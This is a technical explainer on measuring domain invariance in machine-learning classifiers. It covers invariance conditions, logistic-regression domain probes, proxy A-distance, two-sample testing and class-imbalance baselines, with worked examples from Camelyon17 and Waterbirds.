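# Measuring Domain Invariance with Domain-Prediction Accuracy and Logit KL Divergence

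## Classifiers, domains and what invariance can mean

Domain-prediction accuracy and logit KL divergence measure how strongly a trained classifier's internal values or outputs depend on where its data came from. Machine-learning researchers report them for models trained on data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras. Each source is a domain, and researchers call a model domain-invariant when its values behave the same way in all of them. This matters because a model that relies on quirks of its training hospitals may fail at a new one.

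However, "behave the same way" has at least three precise meanings, and a model can satisfy one while violating the other two. Whether a model counts as invariant also depends on which of its values one looks at.

### A tumour classifier from several hospitals

One example is Camelyon17, a public dataset of about 450,000 small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on data from three of the hospitals, used a fourth for validation and tested on the fifth.

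The input x is a patch of 96 × 96 pixels and the class label y is "tumour" or "healthy". Most of the neural network turns the pixels into a vector h, called the features (or representation). In DenseNet-121, the network that Yao and colleagues used here, h has 1,024 entries. The final layer then computes the logits z = Wh + b, one number per class, where W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a vector of learned offsets. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2 for tumour and 0 for healthy become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits.

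Every patch also has a domain label d, the hospital it came from. The classifier does not normally receive d as an input, but staining and scanning differ between laboratories and leave traces in the pixels. Hospitals can differ in their patients too. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, accordingly defined a domain as a joint distribution of inputs and classes, which covers both the look of the slides and the share of them that contain tumour. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) separates these two parts explicitly. With capital letters for the random variables, the distribution of the features in hospital d is

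P(H = h | D = d) = Σ_y P(Y = y | D = d) · P(H = h | Y = y, D = d).

The first factor is the share of each class at that hospital, and the second is the distribution of the features within a class. Either can change between hospitals while the other stays fixed, which causes most of the confusion about what "invariant" means.

### Three conditions

The simplest condition is marginal invariance, H ⊥ D, which means that the features are statistically independent of the domain. With tumour and healthy patches pooled, the features have the same distribution at every hospital, so nobody could guess the hospital from h better than chance, or better than always naming the largest hospital if the hospitals differ in size. Muandet and colleagues proposed a method in 2013 that aims for this by shrinking the differences between the domains' pooled distributions while preserving the relation between input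 and class. A later method, DANN, trains a domain classifier alongside the main one and adjusts the features until the domain classifier does badly.

Class-conditional invariance is H ⊥ D | Y. Under this condition, tumour patches have the same feature distribution at every hospital, and so do healthy patches, but the hospitals may see tumours at different rates. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a formal definition and points out that a constant representation satisfies it trivially. A network that outputs the same vector for every patch is both class-conditionally and marginally invariant, but it cannot distinguish tumour patches from healthy ones.

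The third condition, Y ⊥ D | H, reverses the dependence. Among patches with the same features, the chance of tumour is the same at every hospital. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) bases its training method, IRM, on this condition, so "the IRM condition" is a convenient name. The paper's definition requires a single final classifier on top of the features to be optimal in every domain. For the usual loss functions, this amounts to requiring that any feature value found in two domains have the same expected label in both.

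An invented example shows how much the three differ. Hospital A supplies 50 tumour and 50 healthy patches, and hospital B supplies 90 tumour and 10 healthy. Each of three candidate features is either present or absent in a patch, and the table counts the patches in which each is present.

| Feature | A: tumour (of 50) | A: healthy (of 50) | B: tumour (of 90) | B: healthy (of 10) | Only condition met |
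|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 40 | 10 | 72 | 2 | class-conditional |
| F2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | marginal |
| F3 | 45 | 5 | 90 | 10 | IRM |

F1 is present in 80% of tumour patches and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals, so it is class-conditionally invariant. It is not marginally invariant, because it is present in 50% of A's patches and 74% of B's. It also breaks the IRM condition, because a patch with F1 is 80% likely to be tumour at A and 97% likely at B. F2 is marginally invariant because it is present in exactly half the patches at each hospital, but this requires it to be absent from 40 of B's 90 tumour patches. F3 satisfies the IRM condition, since a patch with F3 is 90% likely to be tumour at either hospital, but it is not marginally invariant, since it is present in half of A's patches and all of B's.

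These results do not depend on the numbers chosen. With two classes, if class-conditional invariance holds, the gap between hospitals in how often a feature is present equals the gap in tumour share times the difference in the feature's frequency between tumour and healthy tissue. For F1 that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. When tumour shares differ, the gap in the feature's presence is zero only if the feature is equally common in both classes. Class-conditional invariance also conflicts with the IRM condition, because the odds of tumour given the feature are the hospital's overall odds times a factor that depends only on the feature. B's overall odds are nine times A's (9:1 against 1:1), so its odds given F1 are also nine times A's (36:1 against 4:1). These two conditions can both hold only if the feature separates the classes perfectly. Marginal invariance and the IRM condition cannot both hold here,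 because together they would make the tumour shares equal.

If the class shares are equal to begin with, the conflict largely disappears, and class-conditional invariance then implies both of the other conditions.

The class shares in the table come from an example that Arjovsky and colleagues use to warn against matching marginal distributions. Suppose a classifier is perfect at A and must label the same share of patches as tumour at B. It then labels 50 of B's 100 patches as tumour, so it misses at least 40 tumours and its accuracy is at most 60%. Without that constraint, it could have stayed at 100%. Marginal matching can also fail when the class shares are the same in both domains. Wu and colleagues describe "label-flipping" features, whose correlation with the class reverses between domains. Suppose dark staining marks 80% of tumours and 20% of healthy patches at one hospital, and the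 reverse at another. If half the patches at each hospital are tumour, half are dark at each. Marginal invariance holds exactly, but the accuracy of a classifier based on staining falls from 80% at the first hospital to 20% at the second.

The right condition depends on why the domains differ. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) proved in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that, within a family of causal models, no single fixed condition of this kind suits every shift. In their experiments on handwritten digits with shifting colours, a method that matches marginal distributions reached 29.7% accuracy on the unseen domain, and its class-conditional version reached 29.4%. IRM reached 50.0%, and their own method, which picks the condition from knowledge of how the data arose, reached 70.4%. On rotated digits, all four scored between 61% and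 63%. For hospital data, marginal and class-conditional invariance are both reasonable demands if the hospitals differ only in staining, but neither is reasonable if the hospitals also see different kinds of patient, so that the real causes of the diagnosis vary with the hospital.

### Features and outputs

Each of these conditions can be applied to the features h or to the logits z, and may hold for one but not the other. The logits are a function of the features, so if the features are marginally or class-conditionally invariant, the logits are too. The IRM condition may not carry over, because the final layer may discard the information that made the tumour rates agree.

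Invariant logits do not imply invariant features under any of the three conditions. In the tumour example, the final layer reduces 1,024 numbers to two, so the features can contain a lot of information about the hospital in directions that W maps to zero. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this by appending the domain label to the features of a trained image classifier without changing any of its predictions. A probe (a new classifier trained on the frozen features) can then recover the domain from the appended label, although the outputs are exactly as invariant as before.

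"Outputs" can mean either logits or probabilities. If B's staining raised both logits by 3, the probabilities and diagnoses would stay the same, but the logits would reveal the hospital.

In pathology, the features carry a lot of this information. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined large pretrained networks whose features other researchers reuse, and found that the features predict the medical centre more accurately than they predict the tissue source or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that centre-prediction accuracy in that study was 93–99% for all but one of ten models. These figures describe only the features, but some of the information can also reach classifiers built on them. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found that most slide-level classifiers built on such features deteriorated substantially as the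 correlation between centre and diagnosis grew stronger.

### Training methods and datasets

Six training methods recur in the experiments on these measurements.

- ERM (empirical risk minimization) pools the data from all domains and minimizes the average loss, with no attempt at invariance.
- IRM adds a penalty that grows when the final classifier is not optimal in each domain separately.
- IB-IRM adds to IRM an "information bottleneck", a penalty on how much information the features retain.
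- V-REx penalizes the variance of the loss across domains.
- Mixup trains on weighted averages of two randomly chosen examples, with their labels averaged in the same proportion.
- LISA, the method of Yao and colleagues, restricts mixup to pairs with the same class and different domains, or the same domain and different classes.

The datasets, apart from Camelyon17, are these.

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The class is waterbird or landbird, the domain is the background, and most waterbirds appear on water.
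- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green, with the classes 0–4 and 5–9.
- MetaShift, in the version that matters here, consists of photographs of cats and dogs, and the domain is the setting, such as a sofa, a bed or a shelf.
- PACS shows the same seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

Colored MNIST exists in two versions that are easy to confuse. Arjovsky and colleagues define a domain as a batch of digits in which colour agrees with the class at a fixed rate (80% and 90% in the two training batches, 10% in the test batch), and both colours occur in every domain. Yao and colleagues use the colour itself as the domain. Predicting the domain is much easier in their version because it only requires identifying the digit's colour.

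### The origin of the two measurements

Both measurements come from the paper that introduced LISA. Yao and colleagues wanted to show that their method produces more invariant predictors as well as raising accuracy, and they compared it with the other five methods on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and MetaShift. For domain-prediction accuracy, IP_adp, they re-split the data and trained a logistic regression to predict an example's domain from its logits. For logit KL divergence, IP_kl, they estimated the distribution of the logits for each class in each domain. They then averaged the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, over classes and pairs of domains. They interpreted lower values as stronger invariance, and LISA had the lowest on all four datasets.

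IP_adp pools the classes, so it relates to marginal invariance, while IP_kl compares domains within a class and so relates to class-conditional invariance. Neither tests the IRM condition, but an appendix to the paper reports two quantities that come closer to doing so, the variance of the loss across domains and the gradient penalty from IRM.

IP_adp and IP_kl were also both computed on logits. In the main text, Yao and colleagues are careful to call this "function-level invariance". For features, they report a separate KL divergence, IR_kl, in the appendix, but no domain probe. A low IP_adp or IP_kl is therefore evidence about a classifier's outputs, and a claim that its representations are domain-invariant needs a measurement on the features.

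## Predicting the domain with logistic regression

Domain-prediction accuracy is a direct test of marginal invariance. A researcher trains a probe to predict the domain from a frozen model's logits or features, then measures how often the probe is correct on new examples.

### The procedure

The researcher first runs every example through the trained network without changing its weights and stores a vector v with the example's domain label d. The vector can be the logits z or the features h. The class label is not used. The researcher then splits the stored data into new training, validation and test sets, each containing examples from every domain. The dataset's original split is often unsuitable because it reserves whole domains for testing, and a probe cannot learn to recognize a domain, such as a hospital, without training examples from it.

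The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. With K domains, it gives domain k the probability

P(D = k | v) = exp(a_k · v + c_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j · v + c_j),

where a_k is a vector of weights and c_k an offset. This has the same form as the network's own final layer followed by softmax, with hospitals in place of diagnoses. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and offsets that minimize

L = −(1/n) Σ_i log P(D = d_i | v_i) + λ Σ_k ‖a_k‖²

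over the n training examples. The first term is large when the true domain gets a low probability. The second is an optional penalty on large weights, and the validation set can serve to choose its strength λ. The probe's prediction is the domain with the highest probability, and domain-prediction accuracy is the share of test examples for which that prediction is correct.

A probe that predicts which of three hospitals an image came from has only nine parameters when it is fitted to a tumour classifier's two logits, but 3,075 when it is fitted to the same network's 1,024 features.

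Yao and colleagues say that they re-split the entire dataset and fit a logistic regression to the logits. They don't give the split proportions or the penalty, or say whether they rescaled the logits or weighted the domains, and their table shows no spread over repeated runs. The penalty probably matters little with two logits and hundreds of thousands of patches, but it could change the ranking of methods on a small dataset or when the regression is fit to features. Suppose one network's logits are ten times smaller than another's but otherwise identical. The regression then needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, which makes the penalty term a hundred times larger, so the first network can appear more invariant only because its logits are small. This is a particular concern for mixup and LISA, because training on averaged labels discourages very large logits. Rescaling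 each coordinate to unit variance before fitting removes the problem in this example.

It is also unclear which domains the probe's data came from. "Entire dataset" suggests all five Camelyon17 hospitals, but the classifier was trained on only three. In *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that supplies this version of Camelyon17, ERM reached 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. The logits for tumour and healthy patches are therefore probably less well separated at the test hospital, and a five-hospital probe can use this difference to predict the domain. Its accuracy would then partly reflect which hospitals the classifier was trained on.

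The patches in *WILDS* come from only 50 slides, ten per hospital, and neighbouring patches can overlap. A random re-split also puts patches from the same slide in both the training and test sets, so a probe with thousands of weights might learn to recognize individual slides, which would inflate its accuracy at predicting the hospital. Keeping all patches from a slide in the same set avoids this, and the dataset records the slide for every patch. Yao and colleagues do not mention doing so, but the effect is probably small with only two logits.

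### What the accuracy estimates

Take two domains with equally many examples, and let P and Q be their distributions over v, with densities p and q. Any rule for predicting the domain amounts to choosing a region A in which to predict the first domain, and predicting the second everywhere else. Its accuracy is

½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A)).

The best A is the set of all v where p is larger than q. For this A, P(A) − Q(A) equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV = ½ ∫ |p − q|, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ TV. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) give an equivalent result in *Representation via Representations*, where the best rule's accuracies on the two domains add up to 1 + TV.

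For example, suppose a single logit follows N(0, 1) at hospital A and N(1, 1) at hospital B. The densities cross at 0.5, so the best rule predicts B above 0.5 and A below it. This rule is correct for 69.15% of examples at each hospital, and the total variation distance is 2 × 0.6915 − 1 = 0.383. Logistic regression can represent the rule exactly because log(q/p) = v − 0.5 is linear in v. The table gives the values for other gaps between the two means, along with two measures explained below.

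| Gap between means (in standard deviations) | Best accuracy | Total variation | Proxy A-distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 53.0% | 0.060 | 0.12 | 54.2% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.383 | 0.77 | 76.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.683 | 1.37 | 92.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.954 | 1.91 | 99.8% |

A logistic regression's accuracy will generally be below ½ + ½ TV. With two domains, the model's decision boundary is flat, but the boundary of the best region may be curved. The model also has finite training data, and it minimizes the log loss above, which is not quite the same as minimizing errors. Apart from sampling error in the test set, its accuracy is a lower bound on how well the domain can be predicted.

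One can also define a distance that allows for the limits of the probe. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, the paper on DANN, take theirs from earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues. For a class H of two-way classifiers η, such as all linear ones, the H-divergence is

d_H(P, Q) = 2 max over η in H of |P(η = 1) − Q(η = 1)|.

This is twice the largest gap P(A) − Q(A) when A must be a region that some classifier in H can pick out. If H contains the reverse of each of its rules, as the linear rules do, then by the accuracy formula above the lowest error that H can achieve is ε = ½ − ¼ d_H. Solving for d_H gives

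d_H = 2(1 − 2ε).

Finding the best classifier in H exactly is usually too hard, so Ben-David and colleagues proposed training an ordinary classifier and using its error for ε. They called the result the proxy A-distance. It is 0 when the error is 50% and 2 when there are no errors. In the example, ε is 0.3085 and the distance is 0.77, exactly twice the total variation because the best rule there is linear. Ganin and colleagues compute the distance with either a linear classifier or a deeper network, and report the error on examples the probe wasn't trained on. Some researchers, including Deng and colleagues, omit the leading 2 in the H-divergence, so their version runs from 0 to 1.

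For two balanced domains, then, proxy A-distance and domain-prediction accuracy are the same measurement on different scales. Ben-David and colleagues were interested in proxy A-distance because it appears in a bound on a classifier's error in a new domain. A later section covers this bound.

*Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) restates and proves the formula for finite samples when the two samples are of equal size. Ganin and colleagues' version allows samples of different sizes and uses a separate error rate for each domain, so ε has to be the mean of the two error rates. Suppose hospital A supplies nine times as many examples as hospital B, and the two distributions are identical. A probe that always predicts A has an overall error of 10%, which would give a proxy A-distance of 1.6. The mean of its two error rates (0% and 100%) is 50%, which gives the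 correct value of 0.

With K equally large domains, the best possible accuracy is (1/K) ∫ max_k p_k. Deng and colleagues show that the corresponding sum of the per-domain accuracies is at least 1, and equals 1 only if all the distributions are identical, so chance accuracy is 1/K. An accuracy of 50% is therefore chance level for two domains but far above the 20% chance level for five.

Different situations can also produce the same accuracy. If two of three hospitals are indistinguishable and the third is completely distinct, the best accuracy is 66.7%, but three hospitals that all overlap moderately can also give 66.7%. Training a probe on each pair of hospitals would distinguish these cases. Even with two hospitals, an accuracy of 75% could mean that half the examples identify their hospital perfectly and the rest carry no information about it, or that every example carries a moderate amount.

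The probe's probabilities can help find examples that could plausibly have come from either domain. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, train a domain classifier on inputs or learned features for this purpose. When the domains are equally large, they weight each example from the first domain in proportion to its predicted probability of coming from the second, and vice versa. This lets them compare a model's errors in the two domains on the region that both share.

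### Telling a result from chance

Statisticians use the same procedure to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They label each example by the sample it came from, shuffle and split the examples, train a classifier and compute its held-out accuracy. The additional step is to calculate how likely such an accuracy would be if the two distributions were identical. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses this test for samples of equal size.

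In that case no classifier can do better than a coin toss, and the number of correct predictions among n independent test examples follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the accuracy is 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 test examples, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000.

Suppose the probe's true accuracy is 53%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power of the test, meaning the probability that it detects a real difference. If the true accuracy is ½ + m and the test accepts a false-alarm rate of α, then

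power ≈ Φ( (m√n − ½ Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − m²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With m = 0.03 and α = 5%, a test set of 200 examples detects the difference only 21% of the time. About 750 examples are needed for even odds, and about 1,700 for an 80% chance. To tell 51% from 50% with the same 80% chance takes about 15,500.

Large differences between domains need far fewer test examples. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network as the probe to tell apart machine-learning conference papers from different subject areas. Test sets of 138 to 394 papers were enough for a power of 1.00 on all five pairs of areas. When both samples came from the same area, the false-alarm rate was 0.2%.

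They also point out that a more flexible classifier can find more complicated differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer examples for the test.

These calculations assume independent test examples, but patches from the same slide are not independent. A test set of 10,000 Camelyon17 patches comes from at most 50 slides, so the real uncertainty could be much larger than half a percentage point. One remedy is to shuffle the hospital labels among whole slides, retrain the probe, and repeat this many times. The resulting accuracies show how well the probe does when the labels are random. This method also works with several domains of unequal size.

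An accuracy close to chance does not prove that the distributions are equal. If a probe gets exactly 50% on 1,000 independent examples, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is 52.6%, which may or may not be low enough for the purpose. This limit also applies only to that probe, and another might do much better. For instance, a linear probe misses the difference between two domains that have the same mean but different spreads. To argue for invariance, a researcher would have to decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable, then show that a suitable range of probes stays below it.

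With a very large test set, a reader can make the opposite mistake and take a statistically significant difference for a large one. A tenth of Camelyon17 is about 45,600 patches. If they were independent, an accuracy of 50.5% would be about two standard errors above 50%, yet it corresponds to a gap of only 0.025 standard deviations in the normal example. The accuracy or the proxy A-distance is a better guide to the size of a difference than a significance test, which shows only whether there is one.

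### Domains of unequal size

A classifier that always predicts the largest domain has an accuracy equal to that domain's share of the data. This majority baseline, rather than 1/K, is the reference point for ordinary accuracy, but subtracting it from the probe's accuracy does not fully correct for unequal domain sizes.

Suppose hospital A supplies 90% of the examples in the earlier case of two normal distributions with a gap of 1. The rule with the highest overall accuracy now predicts B only above 2.70, because weaker evidence does not outweigh B's rarity. This rule is correct for 90.1% of examples, while always predicting A is correct for 90%. The margin over the baseline has shrunk from 19.1 percentage points to 0.1, even though the distributions are as far apart as before.

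Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each domain, has a chance level of 1/K regardless of domain size. It helps only if the probe's training is balanced too. The rule that predicts B above 2.70 has a balanced accuracy of 52.1%, whereas the best rule for balanced accuracy still reaches 69.1%. Researchers can obtain the better rule by giving each domain equal total weight in the loss or by drawing the same number of examples from each.

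Another option is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For two domains, this is the probability that a random example from B gets a higher score for B than a random example from A does. It needs no decision threshold, and chance level is 50% whatever the domain sizes. In the example it is 76.0%, regardless of how common B is. With more than two domains, one has to average the AUROC over pairs or compute it for each domain against all the others.

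The test can also use the probe's probabilities directly instead of thresholding them, as *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) does. The odds between two domains equal the ratio of their densities times a known constant, so the resulting test approximates the likelihood-ratio test. It uses the information about how strongly each example points to one domain, which accuracy discards.

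Camelyon17 shows how much the baseline matters. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) gives the number of labelled patches from each hospital. The counts below combine the training patches with the validation patches from the same hospitals, and their total of 455,954 matches the one *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) reports.

| Hospital | Role in the benchmark | Patches | Share of the three training hospitals | Share of all five |
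|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | training | 59,436 | 17.7% | 13.0% |
| 3 | training | 129,838 | 38.6% | 28.5% |
| 4 | training | 146,722 | 43.7% | 32.2% |
| 2 | validation | 34,904 | – | 7.7% |
| 1 | test | 85,054 | – | 18.7% |

The majority baseline is thus 43.7% with three hospitals and 32.2% with five. The number of patches per hospital is mostly a by-product of how the benchmark's creators balanced the classes. *WILDS* explains that they kept almost all the tumour patches and then sampled an equal number of normal ones for each hospital and split, so a hospital whose ten slides contain more tumour has more patches. This balancing means that the class by itself gives essentially no information about the hospital. In the other datasets that Yao and colleagues probed, the class helps predict the domain, so the majority baseline is too low a standard.

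Yao and colleagues report accuracies on Camelyon17 from 45.2% for LISA to 61.4% for V-REx, with ERM at 49.4%. Whether LISA's outputs are close to invariant depends on how many hospitals the probe covered, which the paper does not state explicitly. If it covered three, LISA is only 1.5 percentage points above the baseline and ERM is 5.8 above. One could then conclude that the probe recovers almost no information about the hospital from LISA's logits, at least as measured by ordinary accuracy. If it covered all five, as the paper's wording suggests, LISA is 13.0 points above the baseline and ERM is 17.3 above, so both sets of logits contain substantial information about the hospital.

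The probe could also reach these accuracies by recognizing some of the five hospitals much better than others. The benchmark's creators chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. A probe that recognized this hospital perfectly and predicted hospital 4 for everything else would score 50.8%, slightly more than the result for ERM. The accuracy for each hospital would show how uneven the probe's performance is, but the paper gives only the overall figure.

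Finally, the differences between methods may depend on the training run. *WILDS* reports that ERM's accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points over ten random seeds. Domain-prediction accuracy may vary less, but without repeated runs it is hard to know whether the 2.8-point gap between LISA and IRM, the next lowest, is meaningful.

### Logits or features

The choice of layer can affect the result even more than the choice of baseline. Because the network computes the logits from the features, any rule that predicts the hospital from the logits gives a rule for predicting it from the features with the same accuracy. The total variation distance between two hospitals cannot increase from features to logits.

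A linear probe on the logits computes scores a · (Wh + b) + c, which equal (Wᵀa) · h plus a constant. This is also a linear probe on the features h, so the best linear probe on the features is at least as accurate as the best one on the logits. In practice, a feature probe with thousands of weights may overfit a small training set and score lower than the logit probe. If so, it needs more data or a better penalty, and its lower score isn't evidence that the features contain less information.

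The ordering is not guaranteed for linear probes at earlier layers, because the nonlinear layers in between can rearrange information so that it is easier to extract with a linear probe later on. The same applies to the step from logits to probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear. Only the best possible accuracy over all probes is guaranteed not to rise from one layer to the next.

Domain-prediction accuracy can drop sharply at the final layer. Suppose a network has 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of each feature differs by 0.15 between two hospitals. No single feature predicts the hospital with more than 53% accuracy. A linear probe on all the features can combine these small differences into a gap of 0.15 × √1,024 = 4.8 standard deviations and reach 99.2% accuracy. A logit is one weighted sum of the features. If its weights are unrelated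 to the differences between the hospitals, those differences largely cancel, and the typical gap in the logit is again about 0.15 standard deviations. A probe on that logit would be right about 53% of the time.

This may be acceptable for someone who uses only the classifier's outputs. It is more worrying for someone who reuses the features and trains a new final layer, as is common with pathology models, because the new weights may align with the differences between hospitals.

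## When classes are unevenly spread over domains

A domain probe can benefit from class information even though it never receives the class label. If tumours are more common in one hospital's images than in another's, features that separate tumour from healthy tissue also help predict the hospital. This hardly matters on Camelyon17, where the classes are balanced, but on Waterbirds it could account for almost all of the domain-prediction accuracy that Yao and colleagues report.

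### The label-only baseline

The label-only baseline is the accuracy with which one can guess an example's domain from its true class alone. The best strategy is to name the domain that supplies the most examples of that class, which gives

baseline = Σ_y P(Y = y) · max_d P(D = d | Y = y).

In the first section's invented example, hospital A supplied 50 tumour and 50 healthy patches, and hospital B supplied 90 and 10. Always guessing the same hospital is right half the time. Guessing B for every tumour patch and A for every healthy one is right for 140 of the 200 patches, or 70%. A probe can therefore reach at least 70% on the outputs of a perfect tumour classifier, even if staining doesn't affect those outputs. Feature F1 in that example was class-conditionally invariant, but guessing B when it is present and A when it is absent is right 62% of the time.

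The label-only baseline is also an upper bound on probe accuracy for any class-conditionally invariant representation. The features of such a representation carry no information about the domain beyond what they reveal about the class, so no probe on them can beat a guess from the class itself. If a probe's accuracy is clearly above the baseline, the representation is not class-conditionally invariant. An accuracy at or below the baseline is inconclusive, because the features might reveal the class imperfectly and also carry additional domain information.

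### Guessing the background from the bird

An appendix to the LISA paper gives the number of Waterbirds training images in each combination of class and background.

| Class | On land | On water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Yao and colleagues report no label-only baseline, but one can calculate it from these counts. Always guessing land, the more common background, is right for 3,554 of 4,795 images, or 74.1%. Guessing land for landbirds and water for waterbirds is right for 4,555, or 94.99%. ERM's domain-prediction accuracy in the paper is also 94.99%.

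ERM's score matches the label-only baseline, so a classifier could get the same score by identifying every bird correctly and ignoring the background. ERM's lead over the majority baseline is therefore not enough to show that its logits reveal a lot about the background. The match to two decimal places is probably partly luck, since the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 test images, but IRM, IB-IRM and mixup also come within about half a point of the label-only baseline.

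Even so, the background clearly affects ERM's predictions, since its accuracy was 97.0% on average but only 63.7% on the worst combination of class and background. The pooled probe cannot distinguish such a classifier from one that uses only the bird.

The comparison assumes that the probe's data had the same proportions as the training set, but as with Camelyon17, the paper does not make clear which examples that data included. Waterbirds also has 6,993 validation and test images, in which half the birds of each class appear on each background. Including them would lower the label-only baseline to about 68%, and an accuracy of 94.99% would then mean that ERM's logits predict the background far better than the class does.

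The same appendix suggests that the authors used only the training images. It reports Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two categorical variables, for the class and the domain:

V = √( χ² / (N · min(|Y| − 1, |D| − 1)) ), with χ² = Σ (k − k̃)² / k̃.

Here N is the number of examples, |Y| and |D| are the numbers of classes and domains, k is the count in one combination of class and domain, and k̃ is the expected count if class and domain were independent. V is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are as strongly associated as possible. The appendix describes N as the size of the entire dataset, but the V it reports for Waterbirds, 0.8672, fits the training counts, which give 0.867, while all the images together would give about 0.3. Two logits would also be unlikely to reveal the background of 95% of images in a set where almost a third of the birds are on unusual backgrounds,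 because a classifier whose outputs followed the background that closely would misidentify most of those birds.

### Other datasets

Cramér's V is a quick way to see where the problem is likely to be serious. Yao and colleagues report 0.0004 for Camelyon17, 0.4932 for MetaShift and 0.6000 for their version of Colored MNIST.

With two equally common classes and two equally common domains, the label-only baseline is ½ + ½V. For Colored MNIST this gives 80%, which matches the training proportions, since 80% of the digits in each class share a colour. Class-conditionally invariant logits cannot give a domain-prediction accuracy above this baseline. Mixup's accuracy was 92.3%, so its logits must contain information about colour beyond what the class provides.

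In general, V does not determine the label-only baseline, and it can be misleading when there are many classes. For FMoW, a benchmark of satellite images with 62 kinds of land use, the paper gives a V of only 0.1114 and describes the association as weak. But the formula for V divides χ²/N by 61 for FMoW and by 1 for Waterbirds. Before that division, χ²/N is about 0.76 for FMoW and 0.75 for Waterbirds. The class might therefore be quite useful for predicting the domain on FMoW, so it's better to compute the baseline directly from the counts.

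### Two explanations for a lower score

LISA's domain-prediction accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.28%, 4.7 percentage points below ERM's. This may be because LISA's logits contain less information about the background, or because they track the class less closely, since its average accuracy was 91.8%.

A rough calculation shows how much the second explanation could matter. Suppose the logits reveal only the predicted class, and the classifier makes errors equally often on both kinds of background. A probe that guesses the usual background for the predicted bird is right in two cases: when the classifier is right and the background is usual, and when the classifier is wrong and the background is unusual. At ERM's average accuracy, the probe's accuracy is

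0.970 × 0.95 + 0.030 × 0.05 = 92.3%.

At LISA's average accuracy it is 87.6%. The difference is 4.7 points, the same as in the paper, even though neither of these imaginary classifiers uses the background.

The other methods do not fit this pattern. IRM's average accuracy was 87.5%, lower than LISA's, and the same calculation would have predicted a domain-prediction accuracy of about 84%, but the measured value was 95.12%. Classification errors therefore seem unlikely to fully explain LISA's lower score. The comparison is inexact because the average accuracies come from test images, and the classifiers may have been more accurate on the images that the probe used. Logit KL divergence, on which LISA also scored lowest, avoids this ambiguity about classification errors because it holds the class fixed.

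Domain-prediction accuracy on such data also cannot fall below a certain level without harming the classifier. A linear probe on the logits can always copy the classifier's decision rule and guess the usual background for the predicted bird. This guess is correct whenever the classifier is right and the bird is on its usual background, so the probe's accuracy is at least the classifier's accuracy minus 5 percentage points. The best probe would do no better than the 74.1% majority baseline only if the classifier misidentified at least a fifth of the birds. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound of this kind, which a later section covers.

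### A separate probe for each class

The most direct remedy is to hold the class fixed. A researcher trains a probe to predict the domain using only examples of one class, measures its accuracy on held-out examples of that class, and repeats this for every class. Each probe is trained and tested on a single class, so it cannot use class differences to predict the domain. If accuracy is reliably above chance for any class, class-conditional invariance fails.

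On Waterbirds, though, chance accuracy within each class is 95%, because 95.0% of landbirds have a land background and 95.0% of waterbirds have a water background. A within-class accuracy of 95% could therefore mean that the logits contain no information about the background. The researcher needs balanced accuracy, AUROC or resampled data, for which the chance level is 50%.

None of these makes up for a lack of examples. Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. Setting aside a fifth of them for testing gives 11 test images, and the standard error of the accuracy on this group could then be as high as 15 percentage points. Cross-validation, which tests on each image once, lowers that maximum to about 7 points. With so few examples, a probe on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the network used for Waterbirds, would also overfit badly without a strong penalty. Overfitting is much less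 of a problem for a probe on two logits.

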